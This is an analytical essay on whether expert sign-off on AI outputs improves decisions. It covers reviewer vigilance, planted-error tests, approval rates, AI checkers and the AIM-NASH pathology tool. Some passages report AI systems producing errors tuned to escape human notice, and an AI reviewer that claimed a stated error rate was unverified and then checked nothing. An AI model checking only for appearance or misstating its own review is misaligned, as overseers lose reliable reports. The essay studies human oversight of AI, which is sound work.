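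Wrong advice did much less damage to the pharmacists than to the radiologists. One likely reason is that a pharmacist can check the advice by looking at two pictures, while a mammogram is open to interpretation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations don't reliably reduce this bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. A mutagenicity classification, like a mammogram reading, is harder to verify than the identity of a pill.

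Language models may make this worse because their errors come in fluent, confident prose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that training on human feedback rewards outputs that look right to human judges, so the errors that survive are likely to be the ones people don't notice. The paper argues for this without measuring it, but trials with planted errors suggest that doctors are vulnerable. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for half the physicians and contained serious planted errors for the other half. About 70 per cent consulted it, and the group with planted errors reasoned significantly worse. The course did not fully protect them, and without an untrained group the trial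 can't show whether it helped.

In the randomized trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists working with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, identified most of its hallucinations. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of its responses and described many as mild. But that rate leaves out any hallucinations they failed to recognize.

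### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites a laboratory task in which people found about 93 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 70 per cent when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to need stronger evidence before reporting one.

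Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, showed that experts at work can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. They missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12 per cent. Of the 15 cancers missed at work, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

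The later session was in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference. But motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and the pattern matches the laboratory results. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of the effect in a medical search task, possibly because the task was easy. All this evidence comes from searching images. Reading forty classifications is a different activity, though it shares the feature that matters, a long run of cases with nothing wrong.

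### When the AI gets better

Both problems grow as an AI system improves, because the reviewer has more reason to trust each output and errors become rarer. An impurity agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time makes, on average, four errors in a table of forty entries. At 0.25 per cent, it makes one error in every ten tables, and the toxicologist may go months without finding any.

Whether more errors then escape depends on how much the AI has improved. Suppose it was wrong 10 per cent of the time and the reviewer missed 12 per cent of its errors, so that 12 errors escaped per 1,000 outputs. The error rate then halves to 5 per cent, but she relaxes and misses 30 per cent, so 15 escape. A modest improvement in the AI has made the final result worse. If the error rate had dropped to 1 per cent, no more than ten could have escaped even if she had stopped reading altogether. (The two miss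 rates are those of the mammogram study, borrowed for illustration.)

A reviewer who relaxes isn't necessarily being careless. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find. Let $q$ be the AI's error rate, $c$ the cost in minutes of an escaped error and $R$ the cost of repairing one that she finds. She should keep checking as long as another minute is expected to save more than a minute. That stops being true when the chance that an error remains undetected has fallen to

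$$q\,e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

The right side doesn't contain $q$, and it equals 0.85 per cent with Lijo's example values of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes if it escapes.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors she catches | Outputs that are still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
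| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

In this model, a better AI saves time but doesn't reduce the number of escaped errors until it is good enough to need no checking, because a sensible reviewer catches a much smaller share of its errors as it improves. The model assumes that she knows the error rate. If she thinks the AI is ten times as reliable as it is, but still does some checking, ten times as many errors escape. A company that wants more careful reviews has to make errors easier to find, for example by putting the structure next to each classification, or make the reviewer bear more of the consequences when one escapes.

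### What approval rates show

Coding agents provide a lot of data on how people approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's agent Claude Code can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, and says this suggests that many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's outputs are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those and approves 99 per cent. Someone who reads nothing and rejects one output in a hundred at random also approves 99 per cent. With $p$, $d$ and $f$ for the error rate, detection rate and false override rate as before, the approval rate is

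$$1 - p\,d - (1-p)\,f$$

and a single number can't determine three unknowns. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no. But a rejected plan may contain no error, only an approach that the user didn't want.

Studies that plant errors are more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a general coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing a product that replaces these approvals, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may do better on real projects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight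 use artificial checking tasks like this one, and that few researchers have watched people oversee AI in their real work.

Experienced users also give less manual approval and interrupt more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose over that range, from about 5 to 9 per cent of the agent's work steps. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an interruption rate has the same weakness as an approval rate. We can't judge whether 9 per cent is high enough without knowing how often the agent needed interrupting.

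### The site whose deviations were never serious

Some faults do not show in any single output, so even the most careful reviewer cannot see them. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure or expected result. The tool read the description of each incident, asked a few questions and proposed a risk class. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

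During a periodic review, the company compared the classifications by site and found that the model had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The developers had never trained the model on data from that site, which packaged medicines. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". When an incident report from the packaging site lacked those words, the model rated the deviation low or medium, though some should have been high-risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

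The quality team was doing item review, judging one output at a time. Process review, which looks at many outputs together, exposed the fault. Suppose one deviation in ten is high-risk at a typical site. Five in a row without a high-risk one would happen by chance 59 per cent of the time, but sixty in a row would happen only 0.2 per cent of the time. A reviewer who hadn't kept count of the first 59 reports couldn't detect this from the sixtieth, however carefully they read it.

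A trend like this justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a fault, because a packaging site might really have fewer serious deviations than a sterile one. Process review is also slow. The pattern took months of classifications to appear, and with the impurity agent, patients would have received some of the affected batches by then. Process review would never find a single mistake such as the one about impurity 23, but it could show that the agent calls aromatic amines harmless far more often than past Ames tests would justify. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and concludes that people must supervise agents while they run. The deviation classifier supports the first claim, but live supervision wouldn't have helped, because each run looked as normal as its output.

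The company can also apply process review to its reviewers, which would fit the requirement in the draft Annex 22 to monitor operators. In *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (O'Connell), an interview with two consultants, one of them suggests watching for a correction rate that falls to zero or a sudden drop in review time. A better AI could also cause either change.

### Judging first and limiting the workload

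The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers should decide before they see the AI's answer, so that a wrong answer doesn't sway them. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies with opposite results. Yin and colleagues found that doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they received the advice after making their own first judgement. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first, because those who judged first rarely changed their minds.

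These results concern overall accuracy, but the main purpose of a sign-off is to protect against wrong outputs. A reviewer who sticks to her own judgement gains little from a good AI, but a bad one can't mislead her much either. That could be a good tradeoff when the AI classifies a compound as harmless, because missing a mutagen does far more harm than setting an unnecessary limit.

In their own experiment, Kim and colleagues tested a less demanding version, in which the AI gave advice only when its answer differed from the pharmacist's decision. They measured trust rather than accuracy. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision, the pharmacists' trust in it fell more than when they had seen its wrong advice from the start. An agent that raises too many false objections could therefore lead the toxicologist to ignore it.

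Judging first also means she does the whole job herself, so the software saves little work. The company could have her judge first only on "harmless" calls in families where the software has failed before, plus a random sample of the rest.

Workload limits are easier to impose. The coding testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, which suggests that shorter sessions might help, but the study didn't test a limit. Even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so they would still have missed most of them with a limit alone. A limit would do more for a toxicologist who has the knowledge and evidence to judge the agent's output but is given forty impurities to review late in the afternoon.

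### A first check by another AI

Another AI system can check everything without getting tired. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six (5 per cent) of the 116 it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The post gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, so the check may also have blocked some harmless commands.

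Errors in documents are harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, because different systems found different errors. For the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He didn't measure false alarms, which accumulate when several systems are combined. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes another test, in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

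An AI check would therefore suit calculating an impurity's limit from its class, and perhaps searching for contradictory test results. It is poor at catching impurities that the agent left off the list, so the toxicologist would still have to look for those.

AI reviewers can also trust too much. Lijo had one model check short financial briefs that another had drafted, with nine figures in each. The reviewer could look up any figure in the original company filing. In one test, 30 per cent of the drafts contained a planted error. When told the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When told that the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.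 Whenever a lookup exposed the error, the reviewer corrected it. The experiment covered one model and did not test people, but it suggests that a company should not tell an AI checker how reliable the agent usually is.

What the AI's check does with the errors it finds affects how likely the human reviewer is to notice the rest. If the check removes them without telling her and passes everything else to the toxicologist, the remaining errors are even rarer and she is even more likely to miss them. If it sends her only the outputs it has flagged, errors are common among the outputs she reads. Suppose there are ten errors in 1,000 outputs, the check finds eight of them, and four in five of its flags are correct. She then reads ten outputs, eight of them wrong, instead of 1,000 with ten errors.

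The other two errors are among the 990 outputs that nobody reads, so the company also needs random audits of unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar combination of reviews for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI caught every error it was capable of detecting, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if reviewers checked only flagged cases, and 27 met it if ordinary review continued as well. With a weaker AI, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary review made the programme less dependent on the AI and could find kinds of error that the AI would never flag.

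Auditors can miss errors too. As described earlier, if 59 thorough checks find no errors, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. If the auditor catches only half of all errors, the same 59 clean checks show only that the rate is below 10 per cent. An audit of the impurity agent should therefore use a more reliable check than a second reading, such as an Ames test.

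### Planted errors

Planting errors can make reviewers more alert as well as test them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T among Ls in displays, one in ten of which contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays with a planted T and told them afterwards whether they had found it. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent.

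In a further experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the planted targets mainly helped them find the letter those targets resembled. By analogy, planting mislabelled aromatic amines might make the toxicologist more alert to aromatic amines without helping her notice a boronic acid.

Most other remedies have done worse. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect did not shrink when researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or showed them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also raised false alarms. According to the subtitle of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, where two people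 read each case. If a company already has two toxicologists read every list, planting errors may not make them more vigilant.

Planted errors can measure a reviewer's vigilance as well as raise it, but the two purposes need different numbers of errors. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays, which raised the share with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. That is enough to change how people search, so their score no longer shows how well they normally detect targets. In the hospital study, the inserted cancers raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, probably too little to affect how the radiologists read them. A company that wants to know its toxicologist's normal detection rate should plant few errors over a long period. If it wants to keep her alert, it should plant many and tell her the result each time.

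In many countries, airport screening machines project fake weapons into images of real bags, and a screener who detects one learns at once that it was fake. In the US system, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard get further training. A drug company would also need a safeguard like the one in the study by Evans and colleagues, where the fake patients had invented names and could not enter the official records. If the toxicologist approves a planted wrong class, the software must remove it before the limits reach the factory.

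### How many errors it takes to measure a detection rate

Suppose the company wants to measure the toxicologist's detection rate from the agent's real errors. If 1 per cent of 1,000 outputs are wrong and she catches five of the ten errors, her observed detection rate is 50 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 per cent, which is too wide to show whether she catches most errors or misses most of them. Even for this estimate, the company must establish the correct answer for all 1,000 outputs, since otherwise it can't know about the five she missed.

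If the company plants 100 errors and she catches 50, the interval narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent. For larger samples, the distance from the estimate to either end is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of errors. Halving the width takes four times as many errors, so an estimate within five points either way needs nearly 400.

The difference affects the sign-off condition. With the earlier prices and a 2 per cent false override rate, review is worthwhile above an error probability of 1.6 per cent if reviewers detect 19 per cent of errors, and above 0.4 per cent if they detect 81 per cent. The interval from 100 planted errors narrows the range for this threshold to between 0.5 and 0.75 per cent.

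The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for the choice of planted errors, which can matter more. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89 per cent of planted errors that used another company's figure, which left an obvious duplicate in the draft, but only 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds. *EduPanel* (2026) found a similar pattern with human experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29 per cent of planted errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. Overall, they caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings. A company could therefore report a much higher detection rate by planting crude errors.

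The best source of errors for the test is the company's own past projects, where laboratory tests later exposed mistakes by the agent or its software, including impurities missing from the list. Errors that nobody discovered can't be included, so the test will probably still overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The test also needs correct outputs that look suspicious, because a toxicologist who rejects everything would catch all the planted errors.

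If several toxicologists share the work, 100 errors split among them give a reasonable estimate of how often the group notices errors, but not of how often each person does. With 20 errors each, every individual estimate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That may be precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, which is the most urgent case.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

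These measurements all describe a reviewer at one moment, but years of approving an agent's work may change her skills. Today's toxicologists learned to classify impurities by doing it, while their successors may only ever see classifications that an agent has already made. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) cites a field experiment in which students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, but worse than a control group once they lost it. A version designed as a tutor largely prevented this. Students learning something new are not experts maintaining a skill, but the result suggests that the design of the assistance affects what people retain.

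In Heydari's own model, reviewing gives specialists practice at correcting errors. Three specialists each oversee one AI component, and a case succeeds only if all three components get it right. The organisation has time for one review per period. At the start, each component is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and each specialist would correct 40 per cent of the errors she reviewed. Each review has a 25 per cent chance of raising the specialist's correction rate, first to 65 per cent and then to 90. Each successful correction has an 80 per cent chance of lowering the component's error rate, first to 25 per cent and then to 10.

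Over 30 periods, the best way to assign the reviews produces the equivalent of 29.2 successful cases after costs, with later cases counting slightly less. Random assignment produces 26.3, and the best schedule fixed in advance produces 26.6. A simple rule achieves almost all of the gain by sending the review to the component with the least accurate AI and breaking ties in favour of the more capable specialist.

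The model uses invented numbers for illustration and assumes that specialists never forget anything, which leaves out the most important problem here. Under the rule, reviews stop once every AI component has reached its best level, because a review is then no longer worthwhile, although each component is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. In a real company, the specialists would begin to lose their skill at that point. The rule also requires the organisation to know each specialist's detection rate, which few are likely to have measured.

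If skill fades, some reviews are worth doing even when their immediate benefit doesn't justify the effort. Classifying the sample of impurities before seeing the agent's answers would keep the toxicologist in practice and give the company a yearly measure of her unaided accuracy.

The company should compare that figure with her accuracy before she began using the agent. In an example from Heydari, people's unaided score falls from 80 to 70 while their score with the AI falls from 90 to 85. The AI's benefit seems to have grown from 10 points to 15, even though people do worse with it than before. If the company sets a new baseline for the "no decrease" clause in the draft Annex 22 after five years of assisted work, it will hold the next model to a lower standard.

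## Whether expert sign-off improves the final decision

To tell whether sign-off improves the final decision, the company has to measure more than the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer catches. It also has to count the correct outputs she wrongly changes or rejects, and find out how well she and the agent would each have done alone.

### Four ways to divide the work

The toxicologist can classify all the impurities herself, or the agent can classify them all, with or without her sign-off on each one. Or she can decide some cases and the agent can decide the rest without her.

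Suppose that out of 1,000 impurities, the agent alone gets 40 wrong and the toxicologist alone gets 100 wrong. When she reviews the agent's classifications, she corrects half of its errors but also changes 3 per cent of its correct answers. With $p$, $d$ and $f$ for the error rate, detection rate and false override rate as before, the share of wrong decisions after her sign-off is

$$p(1-d) + (1-p)f = 0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 0.03 \approx 0.049$$

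In the split, the agent hands the expert the 100 impurities it is least sure of, including 25 of the 40 it got wrong. She gets 15 of those 100 wrong.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Toxicologist alone | 100 |
| Agent, with her sign-off on everything | 49 |
| Agent alone | 40 |
| Split | 30 |

The agent would have made 40 errors alone, and the toxicologist's review added nine. The company has to test the agent alone to discover this. If it tested only the toxicologist with and without the agent, it would find that the agent halved her errors, and it might conclude that the combination works, even though all of the improvement came from the agent.

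The table counts all errors equally, so her sign-off could still be worth having if the errors she corrects would do much more harm than the ones she introduces.

Few studies include enough of the four arrangements to show whether expert sign-off improves the final decision. The industry survey of mutagenicity predictions found that software plus an expert did better than software alone, but the survey covered only compounds that the software had cleared. Lin and Yeh made no such comparison for their mandatory gates for systematic reviews.

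### A tool that scores liver biopsies

The maker of AIM-NASH, a clinical trial tool, has published the tool's results both with and without the expert's review. AIM-NASH scores biopsies from people with MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials use the scores to decide who can enrol and whether the drug worked.

A pathologist normally scores four features: fat (steatosis) from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen or "ballooned" liver cells from 0 to 2, and scarring (fibrosis) from 0 to 4. Experts often disagree. Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, found that pairs of pathologists gave the same inflammation score only 45 per cent of the time and the same fibrosis stage 62 per cent of the time. PathAI, the tool's maker, cites a more extreme example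 in its answers to questions from the EMA, *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023). Experts marked about a hundred cells in one image as possibly ballooned, and all of them agreed on only one.

The EMA qualified AIM-NASH in early 2025, meaning it accepts the tool for a defined use in trials. In December, FDA (2025) announced that it had also qualified AIM-NASH, the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. Trials often rely on a panel of three experts, but with AIM-NASH a single pathologist reviews the tool's scores.

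The review works like this:

1. The pathologist checks that the slides are good enough to score and looks for signs of other diseases.
2. She compares each of the tool's four scores with her own view of the slide.
3. If she differs from the tool by no more than one point, the tool's score stands.
4. If she differs by two points or more, she rejects the score and a second pathologist reviews it. If the two pathologists disagree, they discuss the case.

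### What the pathologists' review added

PathAI tested the tool on about 1,500 biopsies from three completed trials. To set the reference score for each biopsy, two experts scored it separately and a third broke ties. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies unaided, with at least three reading each one. Six pathologists reviewed the tool's scores.

The test measured agreement with the panel by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. Larger disagreements lower it more than small ones. The tool passed if its kappa was no more than 0.1 below that of the unaided pathologists, after allowing for chance variation. These results come from the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025).

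| Feature | Pathologists unaided | Algorithm alone | Algorithm with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The reviewed scores were clearly better than the unaided ones for inflammation and ballooning, and not inferior for steatosis and fibrosis. But the algorithm did almost as well without review. The pathologists' review added 0.001 to 0.003 on three features and 0.017 on fibrosis. The confidence intervals for fibrosis overlap heavily (0.608 to 0.661 for the algorithm alone, 0.627 to 0.676 with review).

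Even the small gain on fibrosis may not come from the pathologists' corrections. The reviewed results cover 23 fewer biopsies than the algorithm-only results, and the pathologists had declined to score some slides. If those slides were hard to read, leaving them out would raise the average without improving any score.

The review made so little difference because few of the tool's scores were rejected. Only a difference of two points or more between the pathologists and the tool could lead to a change. They differed by one point in 15 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the feature, but by two points in only 0.27 per cent of cases for steatosis (about four biopsies) and 1.83 per cent for fibrosis (about 26). Even perfect reviewers could therefore hardly have changed the results.

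### Errors that the reviewers could not correct

After review, 932 of 1,429 fibrosis stages matched the panel's and 497 did not, based on a table in PathAI's second *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, from January 2024. Of those 497, 465 (94 per cent) were off by a single stage. If the panel was right, the rules kept the pathologists from correcting these 465 errors, even when they saw the right stage themselves.

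PathAI has a good reason for the rule, which is to keep each pathologist's personal scoring habits out of the results. On inflammation and ballooning, unaided pathologists agreed with the panel much less than the algorithm did, so letting them change every score they disagreed with would probably have made those scores worse. The rule keeps the false override rate low, but it also prevents a high detection rate.

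When the panel chose stage 1, an early stage of fibrosis, the reviewed tool agreed 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.0 per cent for unaided pathologists. The tool put 34 of these 170 stage 1 biopsies at stage 0, 62 at stage 2 and 15 at stage 3. It agreed with the panel more often than unaided pathologists did at stage 3, by 79.4 per cent to 66.7 per cent.

Many trials enrol only patients at stages 2 and 3, so these errors affect who is enrolled. The panel put 943 biopsies in that range and the reviewed tool put 944 there, but the tool included 140 that the panel did not and left out 139 that the panel had included. PathAI accepts that the tool might enrol a different subset of patients.

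Pathologists also agreed more closely when they reviewed the tool's scores. Their kappas with each other on the same 79 slides ranged from 0.906 to 1, compared with −0.047 to 0.735 for unaided readings. Consistency is valuable in a trial because a change in a patient's score should reflect the disease and not a change of reader. But most of this agreement is automatic, since both pathologists start from the same score and can't change it by one point.

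### "Face value" and what the tests left out

The EMA noticed that the algorithm performed about equally well with and without a pathologist. It told the company that the pathologist's involvement had "face value" but that "the usefulness of the manual supervision should also be justified on data". Any sign-off should be justified this way, but regulators seldom say so this directly.

PathAI replied that a new drug, entry rule or staining method might cause the algorithm to make errors in a real trial, so a pathologist was an important safeguard. It added that the pathologist must judge whether the sample is adequate, confirm the diagnosis and look for other findings, none of which the algorithm can do. These reasons are sensible, but they aren't data showing that the pathologist's review improves the scores. The EMA qualified the tool with the pathologist's review still in place.

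The validation could hardly have produced such data because its slides came from completed trials. A pathologist who thought a slide was badly stained couldn't request a new one, as she could in a live trial. According to PathAI, the algorithm gives a score whenever there is tissue on the slide, although the EMA's opinion mentions seven slides that were too blurry for it to score. A pathologist's main contribution may therefore be to stop the tool from scoring bad samples, and kappa on the remaining samples can't measure that.

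The choice of comparison matters here too. The FDA based its qualification on evidence that assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' readings did. But the tool is meant to replace a panel, so the EMA questioned whether individual pathologists were the most relevant comparison. Pulaski and colleagues therefore also compared the tool with a second panel. On fibrosis, the second panel's kappa with the reference panel was 0.72 and the reviewed tool's was 0.65. On steatosis, the figures were 0.75 and 0.68. The reviewed tool was a little worse on both features, but within the margin of 0.1 that the test had defined in advance as acceptable. PathAI's claim that the tool is as accurate as a consensus is based on meeting that margin, and it somewhat overstates the result.

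PathAI also rescored completed trials to see whether the tool would have changed their conclusions. For a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, slides by PathAI (2022) give a p-value of 0.013 with the algorithm and 0.148 with the original pathologist, so the effect was statistically significant only with the algorithm's scores. A smaller p-value doesn't prove that the scores were more accurate. On one measure in a trial of resmetirom, the central pathologist found response rates of 56 per cent for the drug and 26 per cent for placebo, a bigger difference than the algorithm's 41 and 19 per cent. These reanalyses used the algorithm without a pathologist, so they aren't evidence that expert sign-off improves the decision.

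The company plans to keep measuring one-point and two-point disagreements as trials use the tool, and to compare scores with expert consensus, which would let it check whether pathologists were right to reject a score. The European Medicines Agency also advises drug companies to test whether a drug's apparent effect differs between cases scored mainly by the AI and cases that people scored because the AI's score was rejected.

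### Older human checks in clinical trials

Companies relied on expensive human checks long before they had AI. In source data verification, a monitor visits a hospital and compares the entries in the trial database with the patients' records. Many companies used to check every entry, which amounts to a fixed checkpoint for each one.

In 2014, Sheetz and colleagues examined what source data verification achieved in 1,168 trials. On average, 3.7 per cent of the data changed after a hospital first entered it, but verification accounted for changes to only 1.1 per cent of all data. This could mean there was little to find or that the monitors missed a lot. The figure also doesn't show whether the corrections mattered, since fixing a patient's recorded height is less important than finding an unreported heart attack.

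Outcome adjudication in clinical trials comes closer to an expert sign-off. Doctors at each hospital report events such as strokes, and a central committee of specialists, who usually don't know which treatment the patient received, decides whether each one counts. In a 2016 Cochrane review of 47 trials with about 275,000 patients, Ndounga Diakou and colleagues compared the treatment effects based on the hospital doctors' judgements with those based on the committees' judgements. The average ratio of the two effects was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so on average the committees hardly changed the trials' results.

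Adjudication committees may still have changed many individual decisions. Suppose two equal groups have 200 events on the drug and 250 on placebo, and the committee rejects a fifth of the events in each group, leaving 160 and 200. The committee has overruled the hospitals 90 times, but the drug still appears to reduce events by 20 per cent. Adjudication would matter more if the hospital doctors knew who was on the drug and this influenced their reports.

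Whether a sign-off is useful therefore depends on which decision it is meant to improve. Random errors in biopsy scores partly cancel out over hundreds of patients, although they still make a real effect harder to detect. Errors in classifying impurities don't cancel out, because an unnecessarily strict limit on one compound doesn't protect patients who take a mutagen that the agent called harmless.

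Software can now do much of the adjudication. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a language-processing model could identify which of 4,060 hospital stays from a heart trial were for heart failure. The model agreed with the committee 87 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent after training on data from that trial. Two human reviewers agreed with each other 94 per cent of the time. Because these rates are so close, a committee that signed off on every case would spend much of its time on disagreements that a second committee might settle the other way. It makes more sense for the model to decide the clear cases and for the committee to review the uncertain ones, along with a random sample of the clear ones to check for confident errors.

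### Combinations that do worse than the AI alone

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone is the broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together. It covered 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

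Combining people with the AI tended to beat either alone when people did better than the AI on their own, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is consistent with the formula for the impurity agent, since a weaker reviewer is likely to correct fewer errors and change more correct answers to wrong ones.

The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't measure what current AI can do. Many of the participants weren't specialists, so the size of the loss doesn't transfer to a toxicologist. The pattern is more likely to hold, and it has become more worrying as AI has overtaken people at more tasks. In most of the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, as in a sign-off, and very few tested dividing the work between the person and the AI.

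### Splitting the work in breast screening

The best trials of something close to splitting the work between AI and experts are in breast screening. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard method or to one where an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

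The AI group had 44 per cent fewer readings than the standard group, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0. Finding more cancers could just mean finding more harmless ones, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, which was enough to show that the AI method was no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group, and specificity was the same.

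The trial is strong evidence that experts don't need to give every case the same attention. It doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist improves on the AI, because no mammograms were read by the AI alone. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the cases from the benefit of the marks on the images.

In PRAIM, a German study of about 463,000 women, the AI checked the radiologist rather than the reverse. If a radiologist called a mammogram normal and the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software asked her to look again. This happened 3,959 times (Eisemann et al., 2025). Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected almost three-quarters of the alerts, but those women were not followed up, so the study can't show how often the rejections were right. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, so the comparison between screening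 with and without it was not randomized.

### When the AI is much better than the expert

AI can outperform physicians by a wide margin in diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of published cases, over four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. In October 2026, Microsoft AI published a study in Science, which it describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

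Suppose one of these physicians had to sign off on the AI's diagnoses of the very hard cases. If their errors were independent, 100 cases would divide up roughly like this:

| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 30 | 53 |
| **AI wrong** | 6 | 11 |

If the expert replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they differed, accuracy would fall from 83 to 36 per cent. At best, she would override the AI in just the six cases where only she was right, and raise accuracy to 89 per cent. Even if she corrected all six, her sign-off would improve accuracy only if she wrongly overrode the AI in fewer than six of the 53 cases where only the AI was right. She would have to accept the AI's diagnosis over her own in about nine out of ten of those 53 cases, without knowing which cases they were.

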